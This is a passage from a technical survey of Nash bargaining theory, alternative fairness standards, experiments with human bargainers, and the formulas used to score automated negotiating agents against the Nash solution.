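Binmore and colleagues give a short proof, due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, that the parties cannot reach any other deal. Let m be the least that A can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it goes first. If B refuses A's first offer, B has to give A at least δm in the next round, so B can get at most (15 − δm)/1.5 there. A can therefore get B to accept now by offering slightly more than δ times that amount, which leaves A with almost 15 − δ(15 − δm). So m must be at least 15 − δ(15 − δm), which means it is at least 15/(1 + δ). A similar argument shows that A cannot get more than 15/(1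 + δ).

The model also predicts that B accepts the first offer. Rational agents with full information would have no reason to exchange dozens of proposals the way real agents do.

### Impatience, breakdowns and walking out

Parties may settle because delay makes them worse off or because they fear that something will end the talks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) modelled both cases in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. In each model, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, provided that the analyst chooses the right disagreement point. That point is what the parties get if they bargain forever without agreeing in the delay model, and what they get if the talks break down in the other, as in the model from Osborne's lectures.

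An option to walk out works differently. According to the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, it has no effect unless it is worth more to a party than the Nash solution would give it. If it is worth more to one party, that party gets exactly the value of its option, and the other gets the rest. The table shows the predicted deal in example 2 when B has an alternative worth 2 or 6 and A has none:

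| Value of B's alternative | B gets it after a breakdown | B gets it by walking out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (6, 6) | (7.5, 5) |
| 6 | (3, 8) | (6, 6) |

An evaluator who enters B's alternative as a reservation value is using the middle column, but the right-hand column is the better prediction if B can get that alternative only by walking out. That prediction assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a party can instead leave as soon as its opponent refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final, and the game has several equilibria.

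When the parties are unequally patient, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. Each party's weight is inversely proportional to its *discount rate*, the rate at which delay reduces its utility. If B's rate is twice A's, A has a weight of two-thirds, and the predicted deal in example 2 is (9, 4). If A's rate is twice B's, it is (5, 6.67). The more patient party gets more, although patience gives it no obvious claim to a larger share.

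These results depend on delay shrinking utilities by a percentage. Suppose instead that two parties are dividing a dollar and each round costs each of them a fixed amount. If the party that goes first has even a slightly lower cost, it gets the whole dollar. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost per round. If their costs are equal, there are many equilibria, some of which involve delay.

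### Protocols that maximise the product

Designers can also build the Nash solution into the rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, imagine the designers of different agents agreeing in advance on a protocol. They prefer protocols in which each agent's best strategy leads to the largest Nash product, so the agents don't need to value the product themselves.

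The simplest example is their one-step protocol. Each agent submits one proposal, and the one with the larger product becomes the deal, with a coin toss to settle ties. If B proposes (7.5, 5) in example 2, A gains nothing by proposing (9, 4), because that proposal has a smaller product and would lose. Each agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes most among those with the largest product. Endriss notes that this is stable and efficient, whereas the Zeuthen strategy can have trouble with ties. He also asks why anyone would accept such a protocol. Designers who don't yet know which side of a deal their agents will be on might accept it because it treats both sides alike.

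The protocol requires the agents' utilities, which gives them a reason to lie. An agent that values its goal more does more of the work, so it benefits from understating that value. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two agents that have to rearrange blocks, which takes 8 units of work. Reaching its goal is worth 3 units to one agent and 6 to the other. The gain from cooperating is 1, and each gets half of it, so their shares of the work are 2.5 and 5.5. If the second agent claims that its goal is worth only 5.2, its share falls to 5.1.

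A lie can even lead to a deal at the true Nash point. In an example from Endriss's slides, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two houses. One house is 2 units from the post office, the other is 1 unit from it, and walking to both and back takes 6 units. If they split the houses, the person who takes the far one walks 4 units and saves 2, while the other walks 2 and saves 4. The product of their savings is 8 either way, so a coin toss decides who takes which house, and each expects to save 3.

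Now suppose Bob hides his letter for the near house. He appears to need only a 4-unit walk to the far house, so taking that house would seem to save him nothing. The only deal with a positive product on the declared figures sends Bob to the near house, where he also delivers the hidden letter. He saves 4 every time. An evaluator who knew about all the letters would still find that the deal had the largest possible product. **A perfect Nash score is therefore compatible with cheating.**

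### When rational agents miss the Nash point

Deadlines can move the rational outcome far from the Nash point. Suppose A and B have 50 rounds in example 2, A goes first, and B makes the last offer. If neither party discounts the future, B can wait until the last round and demand everything, so the predicted deal is (0, 10). With a δ of 0.99, working backwards from the last round gives A about 3 and B about 8. With a δ of 0.9, A gets 7.85, almost the same as with no deadline. The deadline matters less when the parties discount more heavily, because a deal in the last round is then worth little. Binmore and colleagues report that when the game without a deadline has a unique outcome, the outcome with a deadline approaches it as the deadline gets later. With little or no discounting, 50 or 100 rounds can still be too few for this convergence to help.

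Limiting the possible deals can also prevent the theory from predicting a single outcome. If two equally patient parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Waiting another round costs a party less than a cent, so it can credibly refuse to concede even one. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, since people usually think about money in finer steps than they think about patience. But software agents often have exact discount factors and choose from a short list of outcomes, so the theory may not single out one deal for them.

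Other settings also have many equilibria. With three parties, any division of a pie can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one-half. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* considers two parties whose payoffs while they disagree depend on their own actions, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. If the parties are patient enough, some equilibria involve delay and waste, even though both are fully rational and fully informed.

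Most real negotiators also lack information about each other's preferences. A party in a strong position may have to hold out to prove its strength, because a weaker party could falsely claim to be strong. Delays that look like stubbornness can therefore be rational.

Private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose an item is worth 0.5 to a seller and 0.6 to a buyer. If both knew this and valued money in proportion to its amount, the Nash price would be 0.55. But suppose each knows only its own value and believes the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They submit sealed prices and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the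 buyer values the item at least 0.25 more than the seller does, so they miss about 44% of the trades that would benefit both.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade when the parties' possible values overlap in this way. They also showed that the sealed-price equilibrium achieves the largest expected gains possible in this example. An evaluator who knew both values would give the failed sale a Nash product of zero, even though neither party had made a mistake.

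## Other standards of a fair deal, and when they disagree

An evaluator who knows both parties' utilities can still doubt that the Nash solution is the fair deal, because the argument for it depends on Nash's axioms. Critics who reject one of these axioms usually turn to the Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian or max-sum solution. In example 2, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give B more than the Nash solution does, and the max-sum solution gives B less.

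### Three alternatives to the Nash solution

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the frontier deal that gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Howard Raiffa sketched the idea in 1953, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived it from four axioms. Write mA for the most A can get from any deal that leaves B no worse off than no deal, and mB for the same quantity for B. The solution satisfies

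(uA − dA)/(mA − dA) = (uB − dB)/(mB − dB)

In example 2, each party could get at most 10, so they should get equal utilities. On the edge uA + 1.5uB = 15, that means 6 each. A keeps two-thirds of issue 1, and B gets the other third and all of issue 2.

The *egalitarian solution* is the deal on the frontier that gives both parties equal gains, uA − dA = uB − dB. It appears in some negotiation software as the Kalai solution. In this example it is also (6, 6), but only because both parties have the same largest possible gain.

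The *max-sum* or *utilitarian* solution has the largest total, uA + uB. In example 2 this is (9, 4).

If B can get 2 without a deal, the four solutions all differ. A can then get at most 9.5, because B has to get at least half of issue 2. B's largest gain is 8.

| Solution | No deal is worth 0 to both | No deal is worth 2 to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7.5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6, 6) | (5.30, 6.47) |
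| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (4.8, 6.8) |
| Max-sum | (9, 4) | (9, 4) |

Reservation values affect the max-sum choice only when they rule a deal out. If B could get 6 elsewhere, it would reject (9, 4). The largest total among the deals B would accept is 12, at (6, 6), which leaves B with no gain.

Evaluators should check which formula their software uses. Vente and colleagues leave the reservation values out of the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, as they do with the Nash product. When B's reservation value is 2, their version still gives (6, 6), which is about half a unit too little for B.

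### Units of utility

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies Nash's invariance axiom because fractions of a largest gain have no units. The egalitarian and max-sum solutions do not. If we double B's utilities in example 2, the egalitarian solution lets A keep about 95% of issue 1 instead of two-thirds, since B now needs a smaller share to match A's utility, while the max-sum solution gives B everything. Both rules therefore require comparing utilities between the parties.

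All four standards are related through changes of scale. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the egalitarian solution after we rescale each party's gains so that the largest is 1. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, describe a similar connection for the Nash solution. Only one rescaling gives a deal both equal gains and the largest total, and that deal is the Nash solution. In example 2, that rescaling multiplies B's utilities by 1.5. Every deal on the edge from (9, 6) to (0, 15) then has the largest possible total, 15, and the equal deal on that edge is (7.5, 7.5). Converted back to the original scale, this deal is the Nash point.

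Rules that fix the units in advance can give a party less than it would expect from a coin toss over who dictates the deal. If the loser of the toss got only its reservation value, each party would expect half of its largest gain, and it seems reasonable to ask that a fair deal give each of them at least that much. Game theorists call this requirement *midpoint domination*. The Nash solution meets it because, once we rescale the Nash point to (1, 1), neither party can get more than 2 from any acceptable deal, so each gets at least half of its largest gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets it too, because it gives both parties the largest equal fraction of their largest gains, and the toss already gives each of them half. Max-sum fails in example 2, where B gets 4 and would expect 5 from the toss. The egalitarian solution fails when we double B's utilities, because B then gets 8.6 out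 of a possible 20.

### When more options mean a smaller share

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives instead. To see why someone might want to, suppose A and B can choose deals at (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), or lotteries between them. All four solutions pick (7, 7). Then a deal at (10, 6) becomes available.

The new deal lowers B's utility under the Nash solution from 7 to 6, even though it seems to strengthen B's position. Whatever utility A demands, B can now get at least as much as before. If A insists on 10, for example, B gets 6 instead of nothing. B still loses because the Nash solution moves to (10, 6), where the product is 60 instead of 49.

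*Monotonicity* forbids this, because it requires that B not lose when A's largest possible gain stays the same and the most B can get at each level of A's utility does not fall. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both satisfy it. Here, both mix the new deal, (10, 6), with (0, 10) to give each party about 7.14. Max-sum, like the Nash solution, moves to (10, 6).

A defender of the Nash solution would answer that the new deal helps A proportionally more than it hurts B. Moving from (7.14, 7.14) to (10, 6) raises A's gain by 40% and lowers B's by 16%. B objects that an improvement in its own options should not leave it worse off.

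Defenders can also point to cases where the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looks odd. In the earlier example, where A and B divide 2 units of utility and B can get at most 1, the cap moves that solution from an even split to 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. B loses a third of its share because the cap removes deals that neither rule would have chosen. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) sides with the critics in such cases, because losing deals can change the balance of bargaining power.

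Nydegger and Owen illustrate the critics' view with two diners who have to order the same dish. One ranks steak first, roast beef second and shrimp third, and the other has the reverse ranking. If only steak and roast beef are on offer, they might well settle on steak. If shrimp is also available, roast beef becomes the obvious compromise because it is the second choice of both. A diner ordering alone who prefers steak to roast beef has no reason to switch to roast beef on learning that shrimp is available.

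The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, invariance to the scale of each party's utility, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. If monotonicity replaces independence, the only rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so no rule satisfies all five axioms. The egalitarian solution satisfies both independence and monotonicity, but it requires the parties' utilities to be measured in a common unit.

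| Solution | Invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | no | yes | yes |
| Max-sum | no | yes | no |

### Test scenarios that hide the difference

In example 1, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all (4, 4). This deal also maximizes the sum, as does every other deal on the edge from (5, 3) to (3, 5), where the total is always 8. Agents that agree on (4, 4) therefore score perfectly under every standard, and their deal does not show which standard they follow, if any. The same is true of any symmetric scenario with divisible issues.

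Normalising utilities can also hide the difference between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. If each party's favourite deal is worth 1 to it and failing to agree is worth 0, the two solutions always coincide. They can differ only when a party has a positive reservation value.

Indivisible issues can change which standards give the same outcome. When the parties in example 2 can split issues only in half, the Nash and max-sum solutions are both (9, 4), while the other two standards both give the even split, (5, 5). An evaluator who wants to distinguish all four standards needs a lopsided scenario, such as the divisible version of example 2 with a reservation value of 2 for B.

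### Bargaining over dollars, chips and lottery tickets

Experiments with people have mostly counted against invariance. Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs of male students bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it evenly. Another ten divided a dollar under a rule that one party could get no more than 60 cents. All ten also split it evenly, although the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give the capped party 37.5 cents.

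The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 2 cents each to one party and 1 cent each to the other. By invariance, they should have taken 30 chips each, for 60 and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the party with the more valuable chips and 40 to the other, so both earned 40 cents.

Nydegger and Owen concluded that the students followed the independence axiom and violated invariance. The evidence for independence is weaker than the evidence against invariance, because students who wanted equal money would also have ignored a cap of 60 cents, which left the even split available. An egalitarian rule applied to money fits all 30 pairs.

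One could reply that money is not utility. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a 1979 experiment they designed to meet this objection. The parties bargained over lottery tickets, and each party's share of the tickets was its chance of winning its own cash prize. Because each party either wins its prize or doesn't, its expected utility depends only on its chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. The Nash solution is therefore an even split of the tickets, however much the prizes differ.

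In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Among 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the party with the smaller prize averaged a share of the tickets 35 percentage points larger than the other party's. A gap of 50 points would have made their expected winnings equal. Among eight pairs in which each party knew only their own prize, the gap was close to zero, as the Nash solution predicts.

Roth and Malouf's follow-up suggests that this success was a coincidence. In two of its games, one party could get at most 75 chips and the other 150, and each chip the first gave up let the second have two more. The Nash solution would give them 37.5 and 75. When the parties did not know what each other's chips were worth, the average gap between their shares was only 2 to 7 chips instead of 37.5, and most pairs took 50 each, apparently dividing equally whatever they could both see.

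The same researchers also tested whether people would give up possible gains for equality. In one game, the first party could get at most a 60% chance of its larger prize and the second at most 30%. An equal split of 30% each would have wasted half of the first party's chance. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30%, and only one on 30% each. This fits a version of the egalitarian solution that stays on the frontier and makes the smaller gain as large as possible.

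### Grapefruit and avocados

Bargainers may choose a deal because it is easy to agree on. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) instead asked people to judge as outsiders, which is closer to an evaluator's position. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. They were asked to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's got 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

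If Jones and Smith both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600. Maximizing the sum gives the same division. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give Smith four of the grapefruit as well as the avocados, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose the equal deal and 2% chose the Nash deal.

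Other groups saw versions in which Smith got less from each fruit, or in which the same numbers described how much the two were willing to pay for fruit they liked. The table shows the percentage who chose each solution:

| What the numbers describe | Smith's value per fruit | Nash and max-sum | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin needs | 50 mg | 2 | 82 (same deal as egalitarian) | 82 |
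| Vitamin needs | 20 mg | 3 | 7 | 82 |
| Vitamin needs | 9.1 mg | 12 | 6 | 38 |
| Tastes | 50 cents | 35 | 28 (same deal as egalitarian) | 28 |
| Tastes | 20 cents | 47 | 28 | 6 |

When Smith's body absorbed less of the vitamin, most people wanted to compensate him with more fruit. But support for giving him and Jones equal amounts of the vitamin fell to 38% when that required giving Smith 22 of the 24 fruits. When Smith merely liked the fruit less, few people wanted to compensate him, and the Nash deal became the most popular choice.

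Another version was still about vitamins and had the same utility set, but it changed how Jones's and Smith's bodies used the fruit. Smith could now use only avocados, and Jones needed some avocado to absorb the vitamin in grapefruit. The deal worth 1,200 to Jones and 600 to Smith now gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith could not use, and half of the avocados. Support for that deal rose from 2% to 38%, while support for the equal deal fell from 82% to 37%.

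These answers are a problem for every standard based only on utilities. The two versions are the same problem under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and max-sum solutions, but the respondents also cared about what the parties were dividing and why they valued it. Their judgements were hypothetical, however, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not test whether people would divide real goods the same way.

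### Free bargaining in Paris and Tokyo

A more recent experiment, reported in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), covers a wider range of unequal situations. It had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain in anonymous pairs over how to divide 150 virtual hens. Each pair had five minutes to exchange offers and messages, and participants earned money for each egg their hens laid. The 12 situations varied in how many eggs the hens laid, how many hens each party got without a deal, and how heavily a party's high earnings were taxed.

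About 86% of pairs reached a deal, and 99% of those deals used all the hens. When the parties were in identical positions, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens evenly. When one party's hens laid twice as many eggs, the Nash solution was still 75 hens each, but the most common deal gave that party 50 hens and the other 100, which gave both the same amount of money.

Taxes on deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway made no significant difference, which is consistent with the independence axiom. Taxes that ruled out the usual deals lowered the taxed party's earnings, which is consistent with the monotonicity axiom. As with the 60-cent cap, people who aim for equal money would satisfy both axioms without considering them.

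Reservation values mattered much less than the Nash solution predicts. In a simple division of hens, the solution predicts that each extra hen a party would get without a deal raises its share by half a hen. The estimated effect was 0.07 hens in most situations, but several times larger when giving both parties equal money would have left one of them worse off than no deal.

Some people accepted equal amounts of money even when this gave them less than they would have got without a deal. When the better-placed party lost 17% this way, 32% of agreements were still equal. That share fell to about 19% when the loss was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%.

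Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with several rules. *Equal division* equalises the parties' total payoffs, whereas the egalitarian solution equalises their gains. *Deal-me-out* also equalises total payoffs unless that would leave a party worse off than no deal, in which case that party gets exactly its reservation value. Some rules give the same deal in some situations, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

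| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |

The results held up with another 84 people, who bargained over plain tokens instead of hens.

These experiments count most heavily against the Nash solution when both parties' utilities are in a unit that people readily compare, such as dollars. If two agents bargain over profits, for example, human users may not find the Nash deal fair. The experiments are weaker evidence when the utilities are scores from 0 to 1 that a designer has assigned to delivery dates and warranties, because anyone who wanted to equalise such scores would first have to decide what a point was worth to each side.

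Negotiations can fail when the parties have different ideas of fairness. In 64% of the failed negotiations that Navarro and Veszteg studied, the party with the worse alternative refused to earn less than its partner, even though the partner's first offer would have left it better off than no deal.

### Cooperative agents with different standards

Software agents can fail in the same way. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train agents separately and then let them meet. The agents may all be willing to cooperate on fair terms but have learned different standards of fairness.

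A simple example is a repeated choice between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both agents choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Max-sum favours Bach, and the egalitarian solution favours Stravinsky. The Nash solution is a shared coin toss between the two, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. If one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, they get nothing in every round, although either concert would be better for both.

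Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that learn by trial and error. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In two lopsided games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same standard and much worse if they followed different ones. In one of the lopsided games, which involved collecting coins on a grid, some agents punished partners for following a different standard, as if they had cheated.

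The proposed remedy gives each agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent detects that its partner is following another standard in its set, it picks again from the set instead of punishing the partner. In the tests, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

Flexibility has a drawback, because an agent that accepts two standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In example 2, an agent for A would rather insist on max-sum, which gives A 9, and an agent for B would rather insist on the egalitarian solution, which gives B 6. If both are stubborn, they get nothing. The agents are now negotiating over which standard to use, and they have the same incentive to hold out as they did when negotiating over the deal.

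Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which axioms a solution should satisfy. Eric van Damme described a more mechanical procedure in 1986. Each party names a solution and demands what it would get under that solution. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every deal that gives a party more than it demanded, then apply their solutions to the remaining deals.

Suppose that in example 2, A names the Nash solution and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A demands 7.5 and B demands 6, which together are more than any deal can provide. If each demand then becomes an upper limit on that side's gain, A's Nash demand stays at 7.5, because the Nash point is still available and the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. B's largest possible gain has fallen from 10 to 6, so its Kalai-Smorodinsky demand drops to 5.45. In the next rounds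 it drops to 5.22 and 5.11, approaching the 5 that the Nash solution gives B. Because B makes all the concessions, it would have good reason to object to the procedure itself.

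## Turning the Nash solution into a score

Negotiating agents rarely agree on exactly the Nash deal, so an evaluator who uses it as a benchmark needs to measure how close they came. Researchers use several formulas for this, and two of them can rank the same pair of deals in opposite orders.

### Distances and products

The usual measure is the *distance to Nash*, the straight-line distance in utility space between the agreement and the Nash point. If the agreement gives the parties uA and uB, and the Nash point gives them nA and nB, then

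distance = √((uA − nA)² + (uB − nB)²)

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses this distance to judge deals between people and a software agent. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag et al.), a report on the 2011 ANAC competition, prints a version of the formula that multiplies the two differences instead of adding their squares. For the deal at (9, 4) in example 2, that version requires taking the square root of a negative number, so the formula is worth checking before copying.

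NegMAS turns the distance into a score called *Nash optimality*, which is 1 at the Nash point:

Nash optimality = max(0, 1 − distance/maximum distance)

The maximum distance is the diagonal of a rectangle whose sides are the two parties' utility ranges, from worst outcome to best. In example 2 both ranges are 10, so the diagonal is 14.14.

Other evaluators use the Nash product itself. Its maximum varies between negotiations, so a product of 36 is hard to interpret without knowing that the best possible product is 37.5. Dividing the achieved product by the maximum gives the *product ratio*, here 0.96.

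All of these measures require both parties' true utilities. Real negotiators usually keep those private, so the measures mainly suit simulations in which the evaluator wrote the utility functions. The raw product also requires the reservation values, and the other three require the whole outcome space as well, because the Nash point depends on it. If the software searches only part of that space and misses the best deal, a product ratio above 1 can reveal the mistake, but a distance measure cannot.

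The table applies the measures to example 2, where the Nash point is (7.5, 5) and no deal is worth 0 to both parties:

| Result | Distance to Nash | Nash optimality | Nash product | Product ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7.5, 5) | 0 | 1 | 37.5 | 1 |
| (9, 4) | 1.80 | 0.87 | 36 | 0.96 |
| (6, 6) | 1.80 | 0.87 | 36 | 0.96 |
| (7.5, 3.3) | 1.70 | 0.88 | 24.75 | 0.66 |
| (10, 0) | 5.59 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
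| (0, 10) | 9.01 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| No deal | 9.01 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

### When the worse deal is nearer

At (7.5, 3.3), A keeps about 78% of issue 1 and half of issue 2. Both parties would prefer (9, 4), which gives A 1.5 more and B 0.7 more. Yet (7.5, 3.3) is nearer to the Nash point, because A's extra 1.5 adds to the distance. An agent trained to minimise the distance could learn to waste utility. Starting from (9, 4), it could cut the distance from 1.80 to 1 by moving to (7.5, 4), which makes A worse off and doesn't help B.

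The distance also depends on the units of utility. Doubling B's utilities changes neither side's preferences nor the Nash deal, but it can change which of two other deals is closer to the Nash point. The Nash point moves to (7.5, 10). The deal at (9, 4) moves to (9, 8), which is 2.5 away, and the deal at (7.5, 3.3) moves to (7.5, 6.6), which is 3.4 away. The first deal is now closer, whereas the second was closer before. Nash optimality also reverses the ranking, because it divides every distance in a scenario by the same number. Its scores for the two deals change from 0.87 and 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.85.

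Normalising both parties' utilities fixes the units but not the ranking. In example 2 both parties' utilities already have the same range, so normalising them leaves (7.5, 3.3) ahead of (9, 4). No other choice of units would remove the fault entirely. B gets the same utility at (7.5, 4) as at (9, 4), and A gets exactly its Nash utility at (7.5, 4), so (7.5, 4) is nearer to the Nash solution in any units, even though (9, 4) is better for A.

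The product ratio avoids both faults. It is the product of two fractions, each party's gain divided by its gain at the Nash point. At (9, 4) the fractions are 1.2 and 0.8, so the ratio is 0.96. At (7.5, 3.3) they are 1 and 0.66, so the ratio is 0.66. Changing a party's units doesn't affect its fraction, and if both parties gain from a deal, making it better for both always raises the ratio.

### What a product ratio hides

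The product ratio falls slowly near the Nash point. When that point is inside an edge of the frontier, moving along the edge raises one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. If that percentage, written as a fraction, is p, the ratio is

(1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p²

A shift of 10% lowers the ratio to 0.99, and a shift of 50% lowers it only to 0.75. This matters when an evaluator sets a pass mark. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test of language models that trade with each other, sets its threshold for fair and efficient deals at 0.20 for the product of the two parties' shares of the possible surplus. The shares add up to at most 1, so the largest possible product is 0.25 and the threshold corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. A 72% to 28% split of the full surplus passes.

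At the other extreme, the ratio is 0 whenever one party gains nothing, so it does not distinguish (10, 0), which gives A everything, from a failed negotiation that leaves both with nothing.

The ratio also combines waste with one-sidedness. If both parties get 98% of their Nash gains, the ratio is 0.96, the same as at (9, 4), where nothing is wasted. An evaluator can separate the two by calculating how far both gains could rise by the same percentage. From (7.5, 3.3), both can rise by 20% before they reach the frontier at about (9.01, 3.96), where the ratio is 0.95. Most of the loss in the original score of 0.66 therefore comes from waste, which contributes a factor of 1/1.2² (about 0.69), while one-sidedness contributes the factor of 0.95.

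Vente and colleagues mention the geometric mean of the utilities, the square root of their product, as a measure of joint utility. Taking the square root of the product ratio does not change how the deals rank, but it makes the number easier to interpret. For (7.5, 3.3), the square root is 0.81, so the deal has the same Nash product as one that gives both parties 81% of their Nash gains.

### Which party came out ahead

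The deals at (9, 4) and (6, 6) have the same score under all four formulas, although the first favours A and the second favours B. They lie on the same edge, at equal distances on either side of the Nash point. To tell whether an agent exploits its opponents or gives in to them, an evaluator also needs a signed measure.

*AgreeMate* (2024), a project that trains language models to haggle over prices, reports such a pair of numbers. Its fairness score is 1 when the price is midway between the two parties' targets. A separate bias score runs from −1 for a deal that completely favours the seller to +1 for one that completely favours the buyer.

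The two fractions that make up the product ratio, such as 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, show which party came out ahead, and multiplying them gives the overall score, here 0.96. Averaging a party's fractions over many negotiations needs more care, because opposite errors cancel. If A gets 1.2 in half of its negotiations and 0.8 in the rest, its average is 1. That is reasonable if the same two parties are taking turns coming out ahead, but if A faces a different opponent each time, half of those opponents got less than the Nash solution would give them.

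### Failed negotiations

Suppose one pair of agents in example 2 reaches the Nash point half the time and otherwise fails to agree, while another pair always agrees on (9, 4). Which pair does better depends on how the evaluator counts the failures:

| Average score | Nash point half the time | Always (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, reached deals only | 0 | 1.80 |
| Distance, with failures at (0, 0) | 4.51 | 1.80 |
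| Nash optimality, with failures | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Product ratio, with failures | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Leaving failed negotiations out of the score rewards agents that agree only when the terms are ideal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports both the average utility over reached deals and the share of negotiations that end in a deal, to separate the quality of agreements from their frequency. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, appear to count failures as zeros. Their Hardliner reached agreement in 49.6% of sessions and had an average utility of 0.496, which fits a utility of 1 from every deal and 0 from every failure.

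When talks fail, NegMAS uses the parties' reservation values as their utilities and calculates Nash optimality from them. In example 2 the score is 0.36, the same as for giving B everything. If B's reservation value rises to 2, the Nash point moves to (6, 6) and the score for failing rises to 0.49, even though the parties still miss every possible gain.

The score for a failure can also fall to 0. In one scenario from the 2011 competition, the purchase of a company, every outcome gave both parties a utility of at least 0.5. If failing to agree gave both parties a utility of 0, the distance from a failure to the Nash point would be at least the length of the diagonal, and the failure's Nash optimality would be 0. An average over several scenarios would therefore penalise failures much more in some scenarios than in others. By contrast, the product ratio of a failure is 0 whenever both parties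 could have gained.

When no deal could have benefited both parties, the product ratio is undefined or meaningless, and a deal that leaves both worse off can have a positive product. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* scores these scenarios separately and treats a lower agreement rate as better. Both that paper and *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of language-model negotiators, give a failed negotiation a utility of 0 and count accepting a price worse than the agent's own limit as a violation.

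### Reservation values and delay

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) multiplies the parties' utilities without subtracting reservation values. Renting and colleagues define the Nash solution the same way, but they removed reservation values from their scenarios, so the omission makes no difference there.

Ignoring reservation values can reverse a ranking when they are positive. If B can get 2 without a deal in example 2, the Nash point is (6, 6). An evaluator who treats B's reservation value as 0 gives (7.5, 5) a product ratio of 1 and (6, 6) a ratio of 0.96. The correct ratios are 0.94 and 1. The same evaluator would give the deal at (9.6, 1.6) a ratio of 0.41, although B would get more by walking away.

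When utilities are discounted over time, the scorer must decide whether to penalise agents for being slow. A common formula, given by Vente and colleagues, multiplies a utility by δᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start of the talks to 1 at the deadline. If δ is 0.64 and the parties in example 2 agree on (7.5, 5) halfway through, they receive 6 and 4. Their product ratio is 0.64 if the benchmark is the best deal at the start, and 1 if it is the best deal still available when they agree.

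The first comparison measures how much value the parties obtained after losses from delay, and the second measures how they divided it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly reports efficiency both with and without discounting. The second comparison is more complicated when a reservation value does not shrink over time. If B can still get 2 elsewhere halfway through, the Nash deal at that point gives A 62.5% of issue 1, instead of the two-thirds it would have given at the start.

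The current version of NegMAS lets organisers set a tournament to ignore reservation values or discounting. Two tournaments with the same agents and scenarios can therefore produce different scores, so anyone publishing results should state which settings the organisers used.

### Averages over scenarios

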